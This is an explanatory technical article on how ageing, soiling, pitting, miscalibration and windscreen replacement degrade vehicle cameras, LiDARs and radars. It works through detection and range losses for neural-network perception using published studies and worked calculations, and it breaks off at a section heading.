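# Sensor ageing, contamination and calibration drift in vehicles and aircraft

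## What changes in a sensor after approval, and why does it matter to a trained model?

Sensor degradation is any lasting or recurring change that makes a sensor's output worse than it was when the sensor was new, clean and calibrated. The sensors considered here are the outward-facing cameras, radars and LiDARs (which measure distance with laser light) on cars and aircraft. In cars, they mostly serve driver assistance systems (ADAS), such as emergency braking and lane keeping, which support a driver who remains responsible. Software turns the sensors' output into a description of the surroundings, and much of that software now consists of neural networks trained on recorded examples.

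Developers collect the training examples and test the network before the vehicle goes into service. The vehicle then spends a decade or more outdoors. Stones chip the windscreen, salt dries on the radar cover, a garage refits a bumper, and the network keeps processing the altered sensor data. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) looked for a robust body of research on the effects of such changes and did not find one. The study also included tests of artificially degraded sensors.

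### How the three sensors form their output

A camera is a passive sensor that records light from the sun, street lamps or headlights and emits none itself. A lens focuses the light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells. A colour filter over the grid admits red, green or blue to each cell, and a chip called the image signal processor reconstructs full colour and evens out the exposure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of sensor faults with software for imitating them, locates camera faults along this same chain, from lens damage through dead pixels to processing errors. The camera's output is an array of brightness values. Each pixel corresponds to a direction but does not record distance, so software has to estimate depth from geometry or compare the views of two cameras.

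A LiDAR sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes. The light travels to the object and back, so the range is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t the delay. An echo after 667 nanoseconds puts the object at 100 metres, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts that by 15 centimetres. Some designs measure a frequency shift instead of the delay. In many models a rotating head or a small mirror steers the beam, and the output is a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. *Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application* (Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that the detector has to pick a faint echo out of its own noise, so any loss of light that weakens the pulse shortens the detection distance.

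A radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures distance from the delay of their echoes. The change in the echo's frequency, called the Doppler effect, gives relative speed. A car closing at 10 metres per second raises the frequency of a 77 GHz echo by about 5 kHz. Small differences between the signals at neighbouring antennas give the angle. The radar's processor then reduces these measurements to a target list, with a position and velocity for each object and sometimes a label such as "pedestrian" or "guardrail". This reduction makes degradation hard to study. Stowe and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot measure the strength of the received signal against its noise without the manufacturer's tools, and have to infer a loss from missing objects or lower confidence values.

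Sensors in vehicles and aircraft nearly always sit behind a cover. A forward camera is usually behind the windscreen, a LiDAR behind its own window, and a car radar behind the bumper cover or grille. An aircraft's weather radar is behind a radome, a shell that lets radio waves through, and engineers also call a car radar's cover a radome. Whether a material is transparent depends on the wavelength. Stowe and colleagues note that a radar signal passes easily through a plastic cover that would make a camera useless, while thick bumper paint or a sticker can interfere with the radar. LiDAR and radar signals cross the cover twice, so a window that transmits 90 percent of the light reduces a camera's signal by a tenth and a LiDAR's by nearly a fifth (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

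### Calibration, sharpness and detection scores

Software needs two sets of stored numbers to turn a pixel or an echo into a place on the road. One set, the intrinsic calibration, links a sensor's raw readings to directions and distances. For a camera, it includes the focal length and lens distortion. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a lorry 2.5 metres wide spans 50 pixels at 50 metres. If the true focal length then grows by 1 percent while the stored value stays the same, the lorry spans 50.5 pixels, and software that estimates distance from its width will place it at 49.5 metres.

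Extrinsic calibration is the sensor's position and orientation relative to the vehicle or to another sensor. Errors in it can be much larger. If a camera turns sideways by one degree, a car 50 metres ahead appears 0.87 metres from its true position, and a car 100 metres ahead appears 1.75 metres off, about half a lane. Calibration drift is a gradually growing gap between the stored calibration values and the true ones.

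Engineers measure sharpness with the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of contrast that an optical system keeps at each level of fine detail. A pattern of stripes whose brightness varies between 90 and 10 has a contrast of (90 − 10)/(90 + 10) = 0.8. If the stripes come out at 70 and 30 in the image, the contrast is 0.4 and the MTF at that stripe width is 0.5. The level of detail at which the MTF is 0.5 is called the MTF50. If a scratched cover then scatters stray light over the image and adds 20 to every value, the stripes come out at 90 and 50, and the MTF drops to about 0.36 even though the image is brighter. An ISO photography standard describes how to take such measurements, but Stowe and colleagues found no consistent practice for image quality across the car industry.

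A sharp image matters here because it helps a detector find objects, and the usual score for detection is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. The detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence. A box is correct if it overlaps a real object by more than a set amount. If an image contains four cars, the detector might draw four boxes that are, from most to least confident, correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is the share of boxes up to a given point that are correct, so at the three correct boxes it is 1, 1 and 0.75. Adding these values and dividing by the four real cars gives an average precision of 0.69. If the detector scores 0.51 on pedestrians, the mAP is the mean of the two classes, 0.60. If dirt then hides the car that the last correct box had found, the score for cars falls to 0.50 and the mAP to about 0.5. Researchers differ in the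 overlap they require and the classes they count, so scores from different studies are rarely directly comparable. In the basic score, missing a pedestrian just ahead also counts no more than missing one far off on the pavement.

### Removable or permanent, gradual or sudden

The options for dealing with a change in a sensor depend largely on how quickly the change appears and whether it lasts. Some changes go away with cleaning or a return to normal conditions, but others remain until someone repairs, recalibrates or replaces a part.

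| Change | Removable or permanent | Gradual or sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Soiling: dust, mud, insects, salt film, dried droplets | Removable | Gradual as a film, sudden as a splash |
| Pitting: small craters from sand and stones | Permanent | Gradual, one impact at a time |
| Wear of the sensor's own parts | Permanent | Mostly gradual; a broken connection is sudden |
| Thermal drift of the calibration | Largely removable, as the temperature returns to normal; repeated cycles may leave a permanent part | Gradual |
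| Misalignment | Permanent until recalibration | Sudden after a knock, gradual when vibration loosens a bracket |

Chang and colleagues at General Motors use a similar grid for LiDARs, but one of its divisions is based on who can do the repair. They call a failure external if a dealership technician can fix it without opening the sensor, as with a dirty window or a loose bracket, and internal if the whole unit must be replaced. They also separate sudden from slow failures, for a reason that applies to every sensor. Sudden failures give almost no warning, so diagnostics must catch them when they happen, while slow ones show early signs that in principle leave time to act.

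Slow, permanent changes may be harder to deal with in practice. A pitted windscreen doesn't stop being good enough on a particular day, and the loss over a month can easily be smaller than the difference between a bright afternoon and a dull one. Stowe and colleagues concentrated on these changes partly because much of the change comes from exposure on real roads, which the usual heat, vibration and water tests for component durability may not reproduce.

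### Broken, or merely not good enough?

Safety engineers already divide these problems in a different way from the table. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults, which are abnormal conditions that can cause a component or system to fail. A fault can produce an error, which is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and the error can lead to a failure, where the intended behaviour stops. ISO 21448, often known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), deals with hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

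According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 deliberately separates such insufficiencies from faults because they call for different measures. This separation creates extra work, since two sets of safety documents must be kept consistent. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI components, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes.

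Gradual degradation can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If a LiDAR has lost a fifth of its range because its laser has aged, Possenti and colleagues would class the cause as a hardware fault and assign it to ISO 26262. If the cause is salt dried on its window, they would class it as environmental, which belongs with ISO 21448. The two point clouds might look much alike. Even when the cause is known to be an ageing laser, somebody has to choose how much power it can lose before it counts as faulty, somewhere between a 2 percent loss, which is within tolerance, and the loss of most of its power. Possenti and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using "fault" for both cases. A manufacturer with a separate team for each standard can't do that as easily, and each team might leave a problem such as a pitted windscreen to the other.

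### A simple model of the changing input

Some notation helps to state what all this does to a trained network. Let s be the scene, including the traffic, the light and the weather. Let θ (theta) be the condition of the sensor and its cover: how dirty, how pitted, how worn, how far out of alignment. The input that reaches the network is then

x = D(s, θ)

where D stands for the whole path from the scene to the recorded data. Fog in the air belongs to s, and a film of dried fog droplets on the lens belongs to θ. For a camera, a rough version of D is

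x = τ(k ∗ s) + v + n

Here τ is the fraction of light the cover transmits, k is a blur that spreads each point of the scene over neighbouring pixels, v is stray light spread over the image, and n is electronic noise. Dirt lowers τ, usually in patches. Pitting raises v and can widen k, and ageing electronics raise n. Misalignment shifts the whole picture.

Developers train and test the network f with θ close to θ₀, the condition of a new sensor. What they measure is the average loss

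R(θ₀) = E[ L( f(D(s, θ₀)), y(s) ) ]

in which y(s) is the correct answer for the scene, L is the penalty for a wrong one, and E is the average over scenes. After t years the relevant quantity is R(θₜ). The correct answer has not moved, since a pedestrian stands in the same place however dirty the lens is. But the inputs have moved, and a low value of R(θ₀) puts no limit on R(θₜ) without some further knowledge of how f responds to the inputs in between. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift: the distribution of the inputs changes while the correct answer for each scene stays the same.

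The textbook definition is slightly stricter because it requires the correct answer to stay the same for each *input* x. A light, even haze roughly meets that condition. The picture is unfamiliar but still contains the information, so training on hazy pictures may well help. A lump of mud over the part of the image where a pedestrian would appear does not meet the condition, because scenes with and without the pedestrian now produce the same x, and no amount of training lets a network tell them apart from that image alone.

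Misalignment is arguably worse. The camera that has turned by one degree still delivers a clean, sharp picture, but a car straight ahead now appears where a car 0.87 metres to the side used to appear. A single picture may show nothing unusual, so the network may remain just as confident despite the error. More training images alone will not fix this, because the software also needs the new value of θ.

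θ also differs from one vehicle to the next. New vehicles of one model leave the factory close together. Ten years later, one has spent its life on gritted winter roads, another in desert sand, and a third has had two replacement windscreens. A test on one old sensor therefore says little about the spread across the fleet.

### How long the sensors have to last

Stowe and colleagues cite an average age of 12.1 years for light vehicles on US roads in 2021. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) put passenger cars at 14.5 years and light trucks at 11.9. Kirchner (2026), in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*, reports that a Toyota executive told journalists in December 2026 that the overall average had reached a record 13 years. The Korean daily Herald Business (2026), in *새차 너무 비싸* ("New Cars Are Too Expensive"), gives the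 same figure from Japan's Nikkei, up from 10.4 years in 2008.

Stowe and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 specification sheet from Continental, a large German supplier, which lists an expected life of 10,000 hours or 10 years for some long-range car radars. A car driven about 2.7 hours a day would reach both limits at the same time. A private car driven one hour a day runs for only 3,650 hours in a decade, so it reaches the 10-year limit first. A robotaxi that runs 16 hours a day would pass 10,000 hours in under two years.

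The rated life is one supplier's design figure, and a radar does not necessarily fail at ten years. Many of the oldest cars in the US average have no such sensors. But nearly 93 percent of new models in 2019 had at least one ADAS function, and those cars turn ten in 2029. According to Herald Business, more than 110 million vehicles in the United States, about 38 percent of the total, are already between 6 and 14 years old.

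## How much does dirt on a lens, window or radar cover reduce detection?

Dirt changes a sensor much faster than age does. Slush from a passing lorry can cover a window in a second, and rain or a washer may clear it a minute later. The loss of detection depends partly on the material and partly on where it lies, because each type of sensor uses its cover differently. Dry dust thick enough to ruin a camera picture weakens a radar signal only slightly, while a layer of clear water may block most of the signal.

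### Why a speck on the lens looks like a smudge

Opaque dirt such as mud blocks light. A thin film of dust or dried salt lets most of the light through but scatters the rest, so glare from a low sun or an oncoming headlight spreads across the image and lowers its contrast. A water droplet blocks almost no light, but it acts as a small, badly shaped lens and blurs the part of the scene behind it.

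A speck of mud on a camera's cover appears as a blurred smudge, even if the speck has hard edges. This is because a camera focused on the road gathers light from each distant point across the full width of its lens opening. Suppose the opening is 3 mm wide and a 1 mm speck sticks to the cover, 30 mm in front of the opening. Light from any one distant point crosses the cover as a beam 3 mm wide, so the speck blocks at most (1/3)², or 11 percent, of it. The speck also lies in the beams of many neighbouring points, so its shadow is (3 + 1)/30 = 0.133 radians wide, or 7.6 degrees. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is a faint smudge about 130 pixels across.

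A 5 mm lump of dirt on the cover, which is wider than the beam of light entering the camera, completely hides a core about 4 degrees wide and dims the picture around it, out to a total width of about 15 degrees. Twenty-five 1 mm specks have the same total area, but if they are spread over the cover they dim the picture slightly and hide nothing. The share of the cover that is dirty is therefore a poor guide to what a camera will miss.

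### Droplets in front of a camera

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces*, measured both the blur water causes and the objects a detector then misses. They placed single droplets of 1 to 10 microlitres on a cover glass in front of a camera, using one plain glass and one with a water-repellent coating. The edge of a droplet met the plain glass at a contact angle of 66 degrees and the coated glass at 112.5 degrees. If a droplet is treated as part of a sphere, 3 microlitres of water form a patch about 2.7 mm wide on the plain glass and a bead about 2 mm wide on the coated glass, which covers roughly half the area.

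The loss of sharpness, measured by MTF50, followed the same pattern, ranging from about 10 percent with the smallest droplets to as much as 80 percent with the largest. The loss was at most 20 percent on the coated glass and averaged more than 60 percent on the plain glass. When the researchers then sprayed both glasses, the heaviest spray covered 44 percent of the coated glass and 55 percent of the plain glass. MTF50 on the plain glass had already dropped almost to zero at the medium setting.

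Kim and colleagues tested detection by photographing a monitor, which let them repeat the same scenes with clean and wet glass. With clean glass, the widely used detector YOLOv8 reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.989 for the largest human figures and 0.74 for the smallest. Droplets cut the score for the smallest figures to as little as 0.12 in one comparison. On plain glass, a single droplet of more than 3 microlitres cut it to zero, so the reduction of "up to 90%" that the abstract gives for small objects understates the worst case. Small figures suffer most because a blurred patch can cover them completely, whereas a nearby pedestrian extends beyond it.

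These results are for a single droplet in the centre of the glass, which is an unfavourable position. The detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and not on images taken through wet lenses. Still, when the researchers sprayed the glass and tested four detectors of quite different designs on 600 road and surveillance images, all four lost accuracy, and they lost more behind the plain glass. Choosing a different network would probably not have avoided the problem.

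### From lost signal to lost range

LiDAR and radar signals cross the cover twice, so a cover that transmits a fraction T of the power reduces the echo to T² of its clean value. The effect on range depends on how the signal spreads.

A LiDAR beam is narrow. When all of it lands on a car, the car receives the same power at 50 metres as at 100, apart from losses in the air. Only the reflected light spreads out, so the received power is

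P = C T² / R²

where R is the range and C collects everything else, such as laser power and the target's reflectivity. If P_min is the weakest echo that the sensor can detect, setting P = P_min gives a maximum range of

R_max = T √(C / P_min)

so range falls in direct proportion to T. A radar beam is much wider than a pedestrian or a distant car, and its power spreads on the way out as well as on the way back. The received power is then C T² / R⁴ (with a different C), and the maximum range falls with √T. With T = 0.8, the echo keeps 64 percent of its power, the LiDAR keeps 80 percent of its range and the radar about 89 percent. A LiDAR aimed at something thinner than its beam, such as a distant pole, falls between the two rules.

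Radar engineers give losses in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is a factor of two and 10 dB a factor of ten.

| One-way transmission T | One-way loss | Echo left | LiDAR range left | Radar range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 dB | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.80 | 1 dB | 64% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.65 | 1.9 dB | 42% | 65% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 3 dB | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 6 dB | 6% | 25% | 50% |
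| 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The table assumes that the dirt covers the whole beam evenly and leaves the noise unchanged.

### Dirt on LiDAR windows

Ito (2021), in *Impact of LiDAR Performance Degradation Caused by Outer Factors on Headlight Lens*, tested the link between transmission and range directly. Ito works for Koito, a Japanese lamp maker that wants to build LiDARs into headlamps. The test samples were lamp lenses with standardised mud, which let through between 85 and 26 percent of visible light, and others with sprayed droplets. Ito first measured how much of a 905-nanometre laser beam each lens transmitted, then put it in front of a pulsed LiDAR and measured the greatest distance at which the sensor could detect a dark panel reflecting 10 percent of the light. The loss of distance was close to the loss of one-way transmission, as the formula predicts. Mud and small, crowded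 droplets did the most harm. (Koito also offers sensor cleaners, and the presentation ends by recommending one.)

The dirt also made objects appear up to 21 centimetres too far away, while sideways and vertical errors stayed below 0.2 centimetres. Ito attributes the distance error to the LiDAR registering an echo when the rising pulse crosses a fixed threshold. A weakened pulse has the same shape but a lower peak, so it crosses the threshold later. Each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance, so a delay of only 1.4 nanoseconds produces a 21-centimetre error.

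Real road dirt is less uniform than laboratory mud. *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions* (Vargas Rivero, 2024), a thesis, reprints a 2017 paper in which a team from Audi and the Technical University of Munich fixed plastic LiDAR covers to the grille of a test car. They collected 12 covers, each after about two days of driving on a route chosen to be dirty, and measured infrared transmission at 72 points on every cover. On average, eight covers still transmitted 94 percent or more of the light, and the other four transmitted between 65 and 74 percent. Because range is proportional to transmission, those four would shorten a LiDAR's range by a quarter to a third. This proportionality follows from the inverse-square equation given elsewhere in the thesis and matches Ito's measurements. The 2017 paper predicts instead that range falls with the square of transmission,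 but that rule applies to the echo's power. For a cover that transmits half the light, the two rules give ranges that differ by a factor of two.

Transmission can also vary across a cover, so an average can be misleading. On one cover it ranged from 64 to 77.5 percent between points. In a LiDAR that steers a narrow beam, the beam passes through a different small patch of the window in each direction, so a lump of dirt shortens the range only in the direction it blocks. The dirtiest covers also scattered light forwards, out of the original beam.

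The same team aimed a LiDAR through each cover at a panel 19 metres away. The spread of the measured positions grew by 40 to 82 percent with the four dirtiest covers and by 55 to 79 percent with four covers that still transmitted about 95 percent of the light, so transmission alone evidently doesn't predict this error. Some of the variation may be chance, because one of two almost perfectly clean covers increased the spread by 27 percent and the other reduced it slightly. The spread was small in absolute terms even behind the dirtiest cover.

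Contamination can also make a sensor lose its target completely. The trade publication DVN describes a test in which a clean LiDAR received 110 points from its target. Dew, foam, and artificial dirt over the whole transmitter caused severe faults and sometimes left the sensor blind.

The effect of water on a LiDAR cover depends on the shape the water takes and on the type of LiDAR. In *Investigating Automotive Sensor Perception in Rain*, Li, Pao and colleagues (2025) blew artificial rain at five cover materials in a small wind tunnel, at 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, and counted the points that a LiDAR still received from a fixed target. A pulsed LiDAR received almost no points behind covers with contact angles of roughly 70 to 110 degrees, where water forms half-round droplets that cling to the surface and bend the beam away. It did better behind a surface on which water spreads into a flat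 film, and behind an extremely repellent one, from which the beads roll off.

A frequency-modulated LiDAR, which sends a continuous beam and compares the returning wave with the outgoing one, behaved in almost the opposite way. Droplets had little effect, but a continuous film could remove nearly all its points. Li and colleagues suggest that the film disturbs the phase of the wave, although they did not measure this separately. They also think water on the cover matters more than drops in the air. That is plausible, but a small tunnel puts far less rainy air in front of the sensor than 100 metres of road would.

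A coating chosen for a camera may well be wrong for the LiDAR next to it. The coated glass that worked better for Kim and colleagues' camera had a contact angle of 112.5 degrees, just outside the range that nearly blinded the pulsed LiDAR.

Wet snow sticks best between about −2 and +5 °C. *Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) reports that a LiDAR behind a plexiglass plate lost its target faster when tilted than when level. Snow also filled the air in the chamber, so snow on the plate caused only part of the loss.

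### Water and mud on radar covers

A radar can detect objects through a dusty cover but often not through a wet one. In an experiment at the supplier Bosch, Arage, Kuehnle and Jakoby (2006, *Measurement of wet antenna effects on millimetre wave propagation*) identified a water film on the antenna's lens or cover as the main cause of weak radar performance in rain and snow. Water absorbs and reflects millimetre waves, and Chen, Gourova and colleagues (2017, *The Influence of the Water-covered Dielectric Radome on 77GHz Automotive Radar Signals*) attribute the considerable signal loss behind a thin film to both effects.

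Newer tests give numbers for mixtures. For *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025), researchers at Halmstad University and Volvo Cars spread water, standard test dust and mud on a 4 mm polypropylene plate and measured the one-way loss between 76 and 81 GHz:

| Material on the plate | One-way loss |
|---|---|
| Dry dust, 3 g on 7 × 5 cm | up to 3 dB |
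| Water, 3 mL | over 20 dB where thick |
| Wet mud, fine dust | 10 to 13 dB in the wetter areas |
| Wet mud, coarse dust | over 20 dB where thick |
| Dried mud, fine dust | up to 3 dB |

The plate lay flat, so it collected more dust and water than an upright cover would. The dust figure in particular is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. The paper equates a 3 dB loss with 10 percent less range, but its rule that a one-way loss of 6 dB halves the range implies a reduction of about 29 percent for 3 dB.

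The researchers also put muddy plates in front of a working radar, with a simulator that returned the echo of an object 30 metres away. The echo measured 58.3 dB through the clean plate, 41.8 through fresh mud, 47.5 after the mud had dried in an oven for five minutes and 51.3 after ten. These figures include the loss from passing through the plate in both directions. The three muddy readings correspond to about 39, 53 and 67 percent of the clean range. If a clean radar first detects a pedestrian at 80 metres, the muddy one would do so at 31 metres with fresh mud, 43 after five minutes of drying and 53 after ten. In some of the tests with fresh mud, the radar lost the target.

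At 79 to 81 GHz, some dried samples let slightly more signal through than the clean plate did. This may be a measurement artefact, since the researchers suspected resonances in the plate or a calibration error near those frequencies. The increase could also be real. Designers choose the thickness of a radar cover so that the reflections from its two faces largely cancel, and an extra layer usually makes this cancellation worse but can sometimes improve it. Designers can also allow for water on the cover. In *Signal degradation through sediments on safety-critical radar sensors*, Ehrnsperger, Siart and colleagues (2019) modelled the cover and the material on it as a stack of layers. They recovered almost 6 dB by optimising the cover for a worst-case layer of water. If that figure refers to the strength of the received echo, it gives about 40 percent more range.

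Salt and ice are less well documented. The Swedish team used demineralised water, so their figures do not cover road salt. Dry snow and ice weaken a radar signal much less than liquid water does, but wet snow weakens it almost as much as water. Li and colleagues write that in heavy snowfall the wind can press snow on a radar cover into a sheet of ice, and adaptive cruise control often then stops working.

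The position of the dirt matters less for a radar than for a camera or LiDAR. A radar's antennas all transmit and receive through a patch of cover a few centimetres wide, so mud on part of that patch weakens the signal in every direction. Vargas Rivero notes that most researchers describe a dirty radar cover by the thickness of the layer alone, while a camera or LiDAR needs a map of where the dirt is. However, if an uneven layer delays the wave more at one antenna than at the next, the radar calculates the wrong angle.

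### How fast does dirt build up?

There is little public data on this, and one of the more useful measurements is of headlamps, which are close to where many front sensors sit. In *Low-beam headlamps*, Sivak, Flanagan and colleagues (1997) drove a 482-kilometre route, about as far as a typical American drives in ten days, once in dry summer weather, once in wet summer weather and once on salted winter roads. After each drive they measured the lamps before and after cleaning.

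Dirt affected the headlamps most in winter, when it changed the light by more than 25 percent over a large part of the beam in both lamps. The beam tended to be dimmer below the horizontal, where it should illuminate the road, and brighter near and above the horizontal, in places by more than 50 percent, because the dirt scattered light there. A LiDAR whose window lost 25 percent of its transmission would lose about a quarter of its range, although infrared light may not behave exactly like visible light. The left and right lamps of the same car also changed by different amounts, mainly in summer.

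Weather seemed to affect the Audi covers more than mounting height did, at least at the front of the car. The team mounted the covers in pairs, one 41 and the other 72 centimetres above the road. Average transmission never differed by more than about 2 percentage points within a pair, but it differed by more than 30 points between drives. Even drives with the same weather description gave different results. After three drives in changeable sun and rain, the pairs transmitted about 95, 73 and 66 percent. The researchers warn that 12 covers are too few to represent road dirt in general.

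Neither study covers side or rear cameras, which sit in the spray from the car's own wheels. Neither follows a car through a whole winter or shows how often ordinary drivers clean their sensors. A developer who wants to know how many hours a year a rear camera is half covered in dirt would probably have to measure it.

### Cleaning, and coatings that wear off

Most cleaning systems start with a jet of washer fluid and then remove what remains. *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* (2023), a study led by the Korea Automobile Testing and Research Institute, describes the main options. A blast of air is the most common. A wiper removes the most dirt but has drawbacks in cost, appearance and durability. Electric methods shake droplets off with a vibrating element or use a voltage to change their shape until they run off, but the exposed wiring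 is vulnerable. Heaters can melt ice and evaporate dew but don't remove mud.

The Korean team tested the usual combination of washer and air on a polycarbonate LiDAR window. They sprayed on 3.5 grams of a dust-and-water mixture, washed the window at low pressure for one second, blew air at it for another second and used photographs to measure how much of it was clean. When the mixture was wet and contained no more than 30 percent dust, a single wash cleared at least 94.5 percent of the area. Drying the mixture under a heater for five minutes made it much harder to remove. For artificial bird droppings, drying reduced the cleaned share by 62 percentage points. Kaolin, a fine white clay, hardly came off at 50 percent concentration, even when wet. A second wash greatly improved the results for several of the mixtures that were hard to remove.

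This suggests that a car should wash its sensors before the dirt dries, but frequent washing empties the small washer tank. The test used deliberately low pressure, so a production system may clean better. However, the camera recorded only visible dirt, and a surface that looks clean in a photograph may still have a thin film that scatters light. The researchers did not check how much LiDAR range the cleaning restored. Washing can also leave droplets behind, so Ito recommends a continuous stream of air as well as the liquid.

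Water-repellent coatings reduce the need for washing, but they are also exposed to sun, grit and cleaning. In *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*, Peczonczyk, Misovski and colleagues (2022) put three fluorine-containing coatings for camera covers through accelerated weathering, which imitates long exposure in a short time. They tracked the damage through the contact angle and surface chemistry, then repeatedly soiled and cleaned the covers to see how the damage affected cleaning. Their method could be used to distinguish better coatings from worse ones, but not, by itself, to determine how many years a coating lasts on a car.

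The other experiments suggest how a worn coating might affect sensors. A camera cover whose contact angle falls from 112 to 66 degrees would become much like Kim and colleagues' plain glass, where a droplet reduced sharpness by more than 60 percent on average instead of at most 20 percent. A new, extremely repellent cover on a pulsed LiDAR, with a contact angle of 152 degrees, sheds water. But if weathering lowered the angle to 100 degrees, the cover would enter the range in which Li and colleagues' sensor detected almost nothing, and the LiDAR might then detect less in rain than it would through a cover on which water spreads flat.

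## What do pitting, scratches and poor repairs do to sensors and driver assistance?

Washing restores a dirty sensor cover, but it can't fill a crater in the glass or remove the metal mesh from a badly repaired bumper. This damage remains until someone replaces the part, and the new part may differ from the old one in ways that affect a sensor. The windscreen is the main concern for cameras, and the bumper is the main concern for radars.

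### Pits and scratches scatter light

Sand and small stones leave pits in a windscreen, most of them a fraction of a millimetre wide. A pit's broken surface harms the camera's image by scattering light across it, much as a film of dust does. A single pit blocks very little light, like a small speck of dirt. Engineers measure the scattering as haze, the share of transmitted light that a sheet scatters by more than 2.5 degrees.

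A rough calculation shows why a pitted windscreen can seem fine for most of the day. Suppose a pedestrian in shade has a brightness of 50 candelas per square metre against a background of 150, which gives a contrast of (150 − 50)/(150 + 50) = 0.5. Suppose the pits scatter 1 percent of the light evenly over a cone about 65 degrees wide (one steradian). If the sun is behind the car and the average brightness of the view is 1,000, the scattered light adds about 10 to every pixel, and the contrast falls only to 0.45. If a low sun shines straight onto the glass at 20,000 lux, the same pits add about 200, and the contrast falls to (350 − 250)/(350 + 250), or 0.17.

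A wiper blade that drags grit across the glass leaves long, fine grooves along its sweep. Each groove scatters light mostly at right angles to its length, so an oncoming headlamp turns into a streak that can run across a lane marking or a cyclist. Chips and cracks have larger surfaces that also reflect and bend light. Repairers fill chips with resin, and the damage almost disappears if the resin bends light by the same amount as the glass. A mismatch or a trapped air bubble leaves a small, irregular lens.

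There is little direct evidence on how much low-sun glare through worn glass reduces detection. Stowe and colleagues tested damaged covers for NHTSA, and their driving-test procedures include an instruction to avoid unwanted glare. Avoiding glare makes the tests easier to repeat, but it also excludes the conditions in which pits probably impair a camera most.

### Can an optical measurement predict how a network will perform?

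Even an undamaged windscreen acts as a weak lens, because the glass is curved and its thickness varies. Its refractive power in dioptres is the inverse of its focal length in metres, so a patch with a power of 0.1 dioptres would focus parallel light 10 metres away. The angle of the resulting blur, in radians, is roughly the power multiplied by the width of the camera's lens opening in metres. With a 3 mm opening, the blur is 0.0003 radians, or 0.3 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A telephoto camera with a 10 mm opening and a focal length of 5,000 pixels would have a blur of 5 pixels behind the same glass. Cameras designed to detect objects far ahead are therefore the most sensitive to this blur.

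Glassmakers have used refractive power as their main quality measure for decades, originally to protect the view of human drivers. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, argue that it cannot serve the same purpose for cameras. They start from the wavefront error W(x, y), which describes how far each part of a light wave runs ahead or behind after crossing the glass. Refractive power is the curvature of that error along a chosen direction:

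D = ∂²W/∂x² (horizontal) and ∂²W/∂y² (vertical)

An error of the form W = a·xy, one of the basic shapes into which opticians divide such errors, has zero curvature both horizontally and vertically, so the windscreen appears perfectly flat when measured in those directions. But the curvature is a along one diagonal and −a along the other, so the glass focuses light in one diagonal direction, spreads it in the other, and blurs the picture. An extra measurement along a diagonal would reveal this particular error, so the paper's description of refractive power as "fundamentally not capable" seems a little strong. In practice, manufacturers specify only the horizontal and vertical values.

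The car industry is moving towards MTF as an alternative. It describes sharpness more directly, but Wolf and colleagues show that a windscreen on its own has no MTF that a supplier could measure and certify. Engineers can multiply the MTFs of two components only if the components act independently, and a windscreen and a camera lens do not. Their wavefront errors add, and the sum determines the sharpness. If the glass has a focusing error of +0.05 dioptres and the camera one of −0.05, the errors cancel and the image is sharp. If the camera's error is +0.05 instead, the total error is 0.1 dioptres. MTF results from different test sites are also hard to compare, even with nominally the same set-up.

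In *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) used simulation to test whether any of these measures tracks a network's performance. They drew wavefront errors at random, calculated the blur each would cause, and applied it to road images. They then ran two networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian, and compared the networks' scores with several optical measures, including refractive power and MTF. The simulated windscreens lowered the networks' performance, and the existing measures did not appear sufficient for setting requirements.

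Wolf and colleagues propose the "optical informative gain" as a possible replacement. It is the area under the squared MTF curve divided by the same area for a perfect lens, so it covers every level of detail instead of one. It also depends on the camera, so a glass supplier could not apply it to a windscreen alone without assuming a particular lens.

These two papers concern smooth errors in new glass rather than pits, but such errors matter for an ageing car because windscreens are often replaced. Wolf and colleagues note that developers typically collect training images with a single car model and windscreen configuration. Some use a camera on the roof, with no windscreen in front of it. A replacement windscreen changes the input again. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that windscreen errors cut the accuracy of traffic-sign classification by up to ten percent. Recalibration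 after the replacement corrects the camera's aim but does not remove blur.

Owners can save a little money by choosing aftermarket glass over factory glass. Stowe and colleagues quote 2018 figures from the American Automobile Association (AAA) of $1,200 to $1,600 for a windscreen replacement with aftermarket glass and $1,300 to $1,650 with factory glass. Industry experts they interviewed named glass with the wrong coating as a permanent form of degradation, but the study's driving tests did not include a replacement windscreen.

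### Artificial damage for repeatable tests

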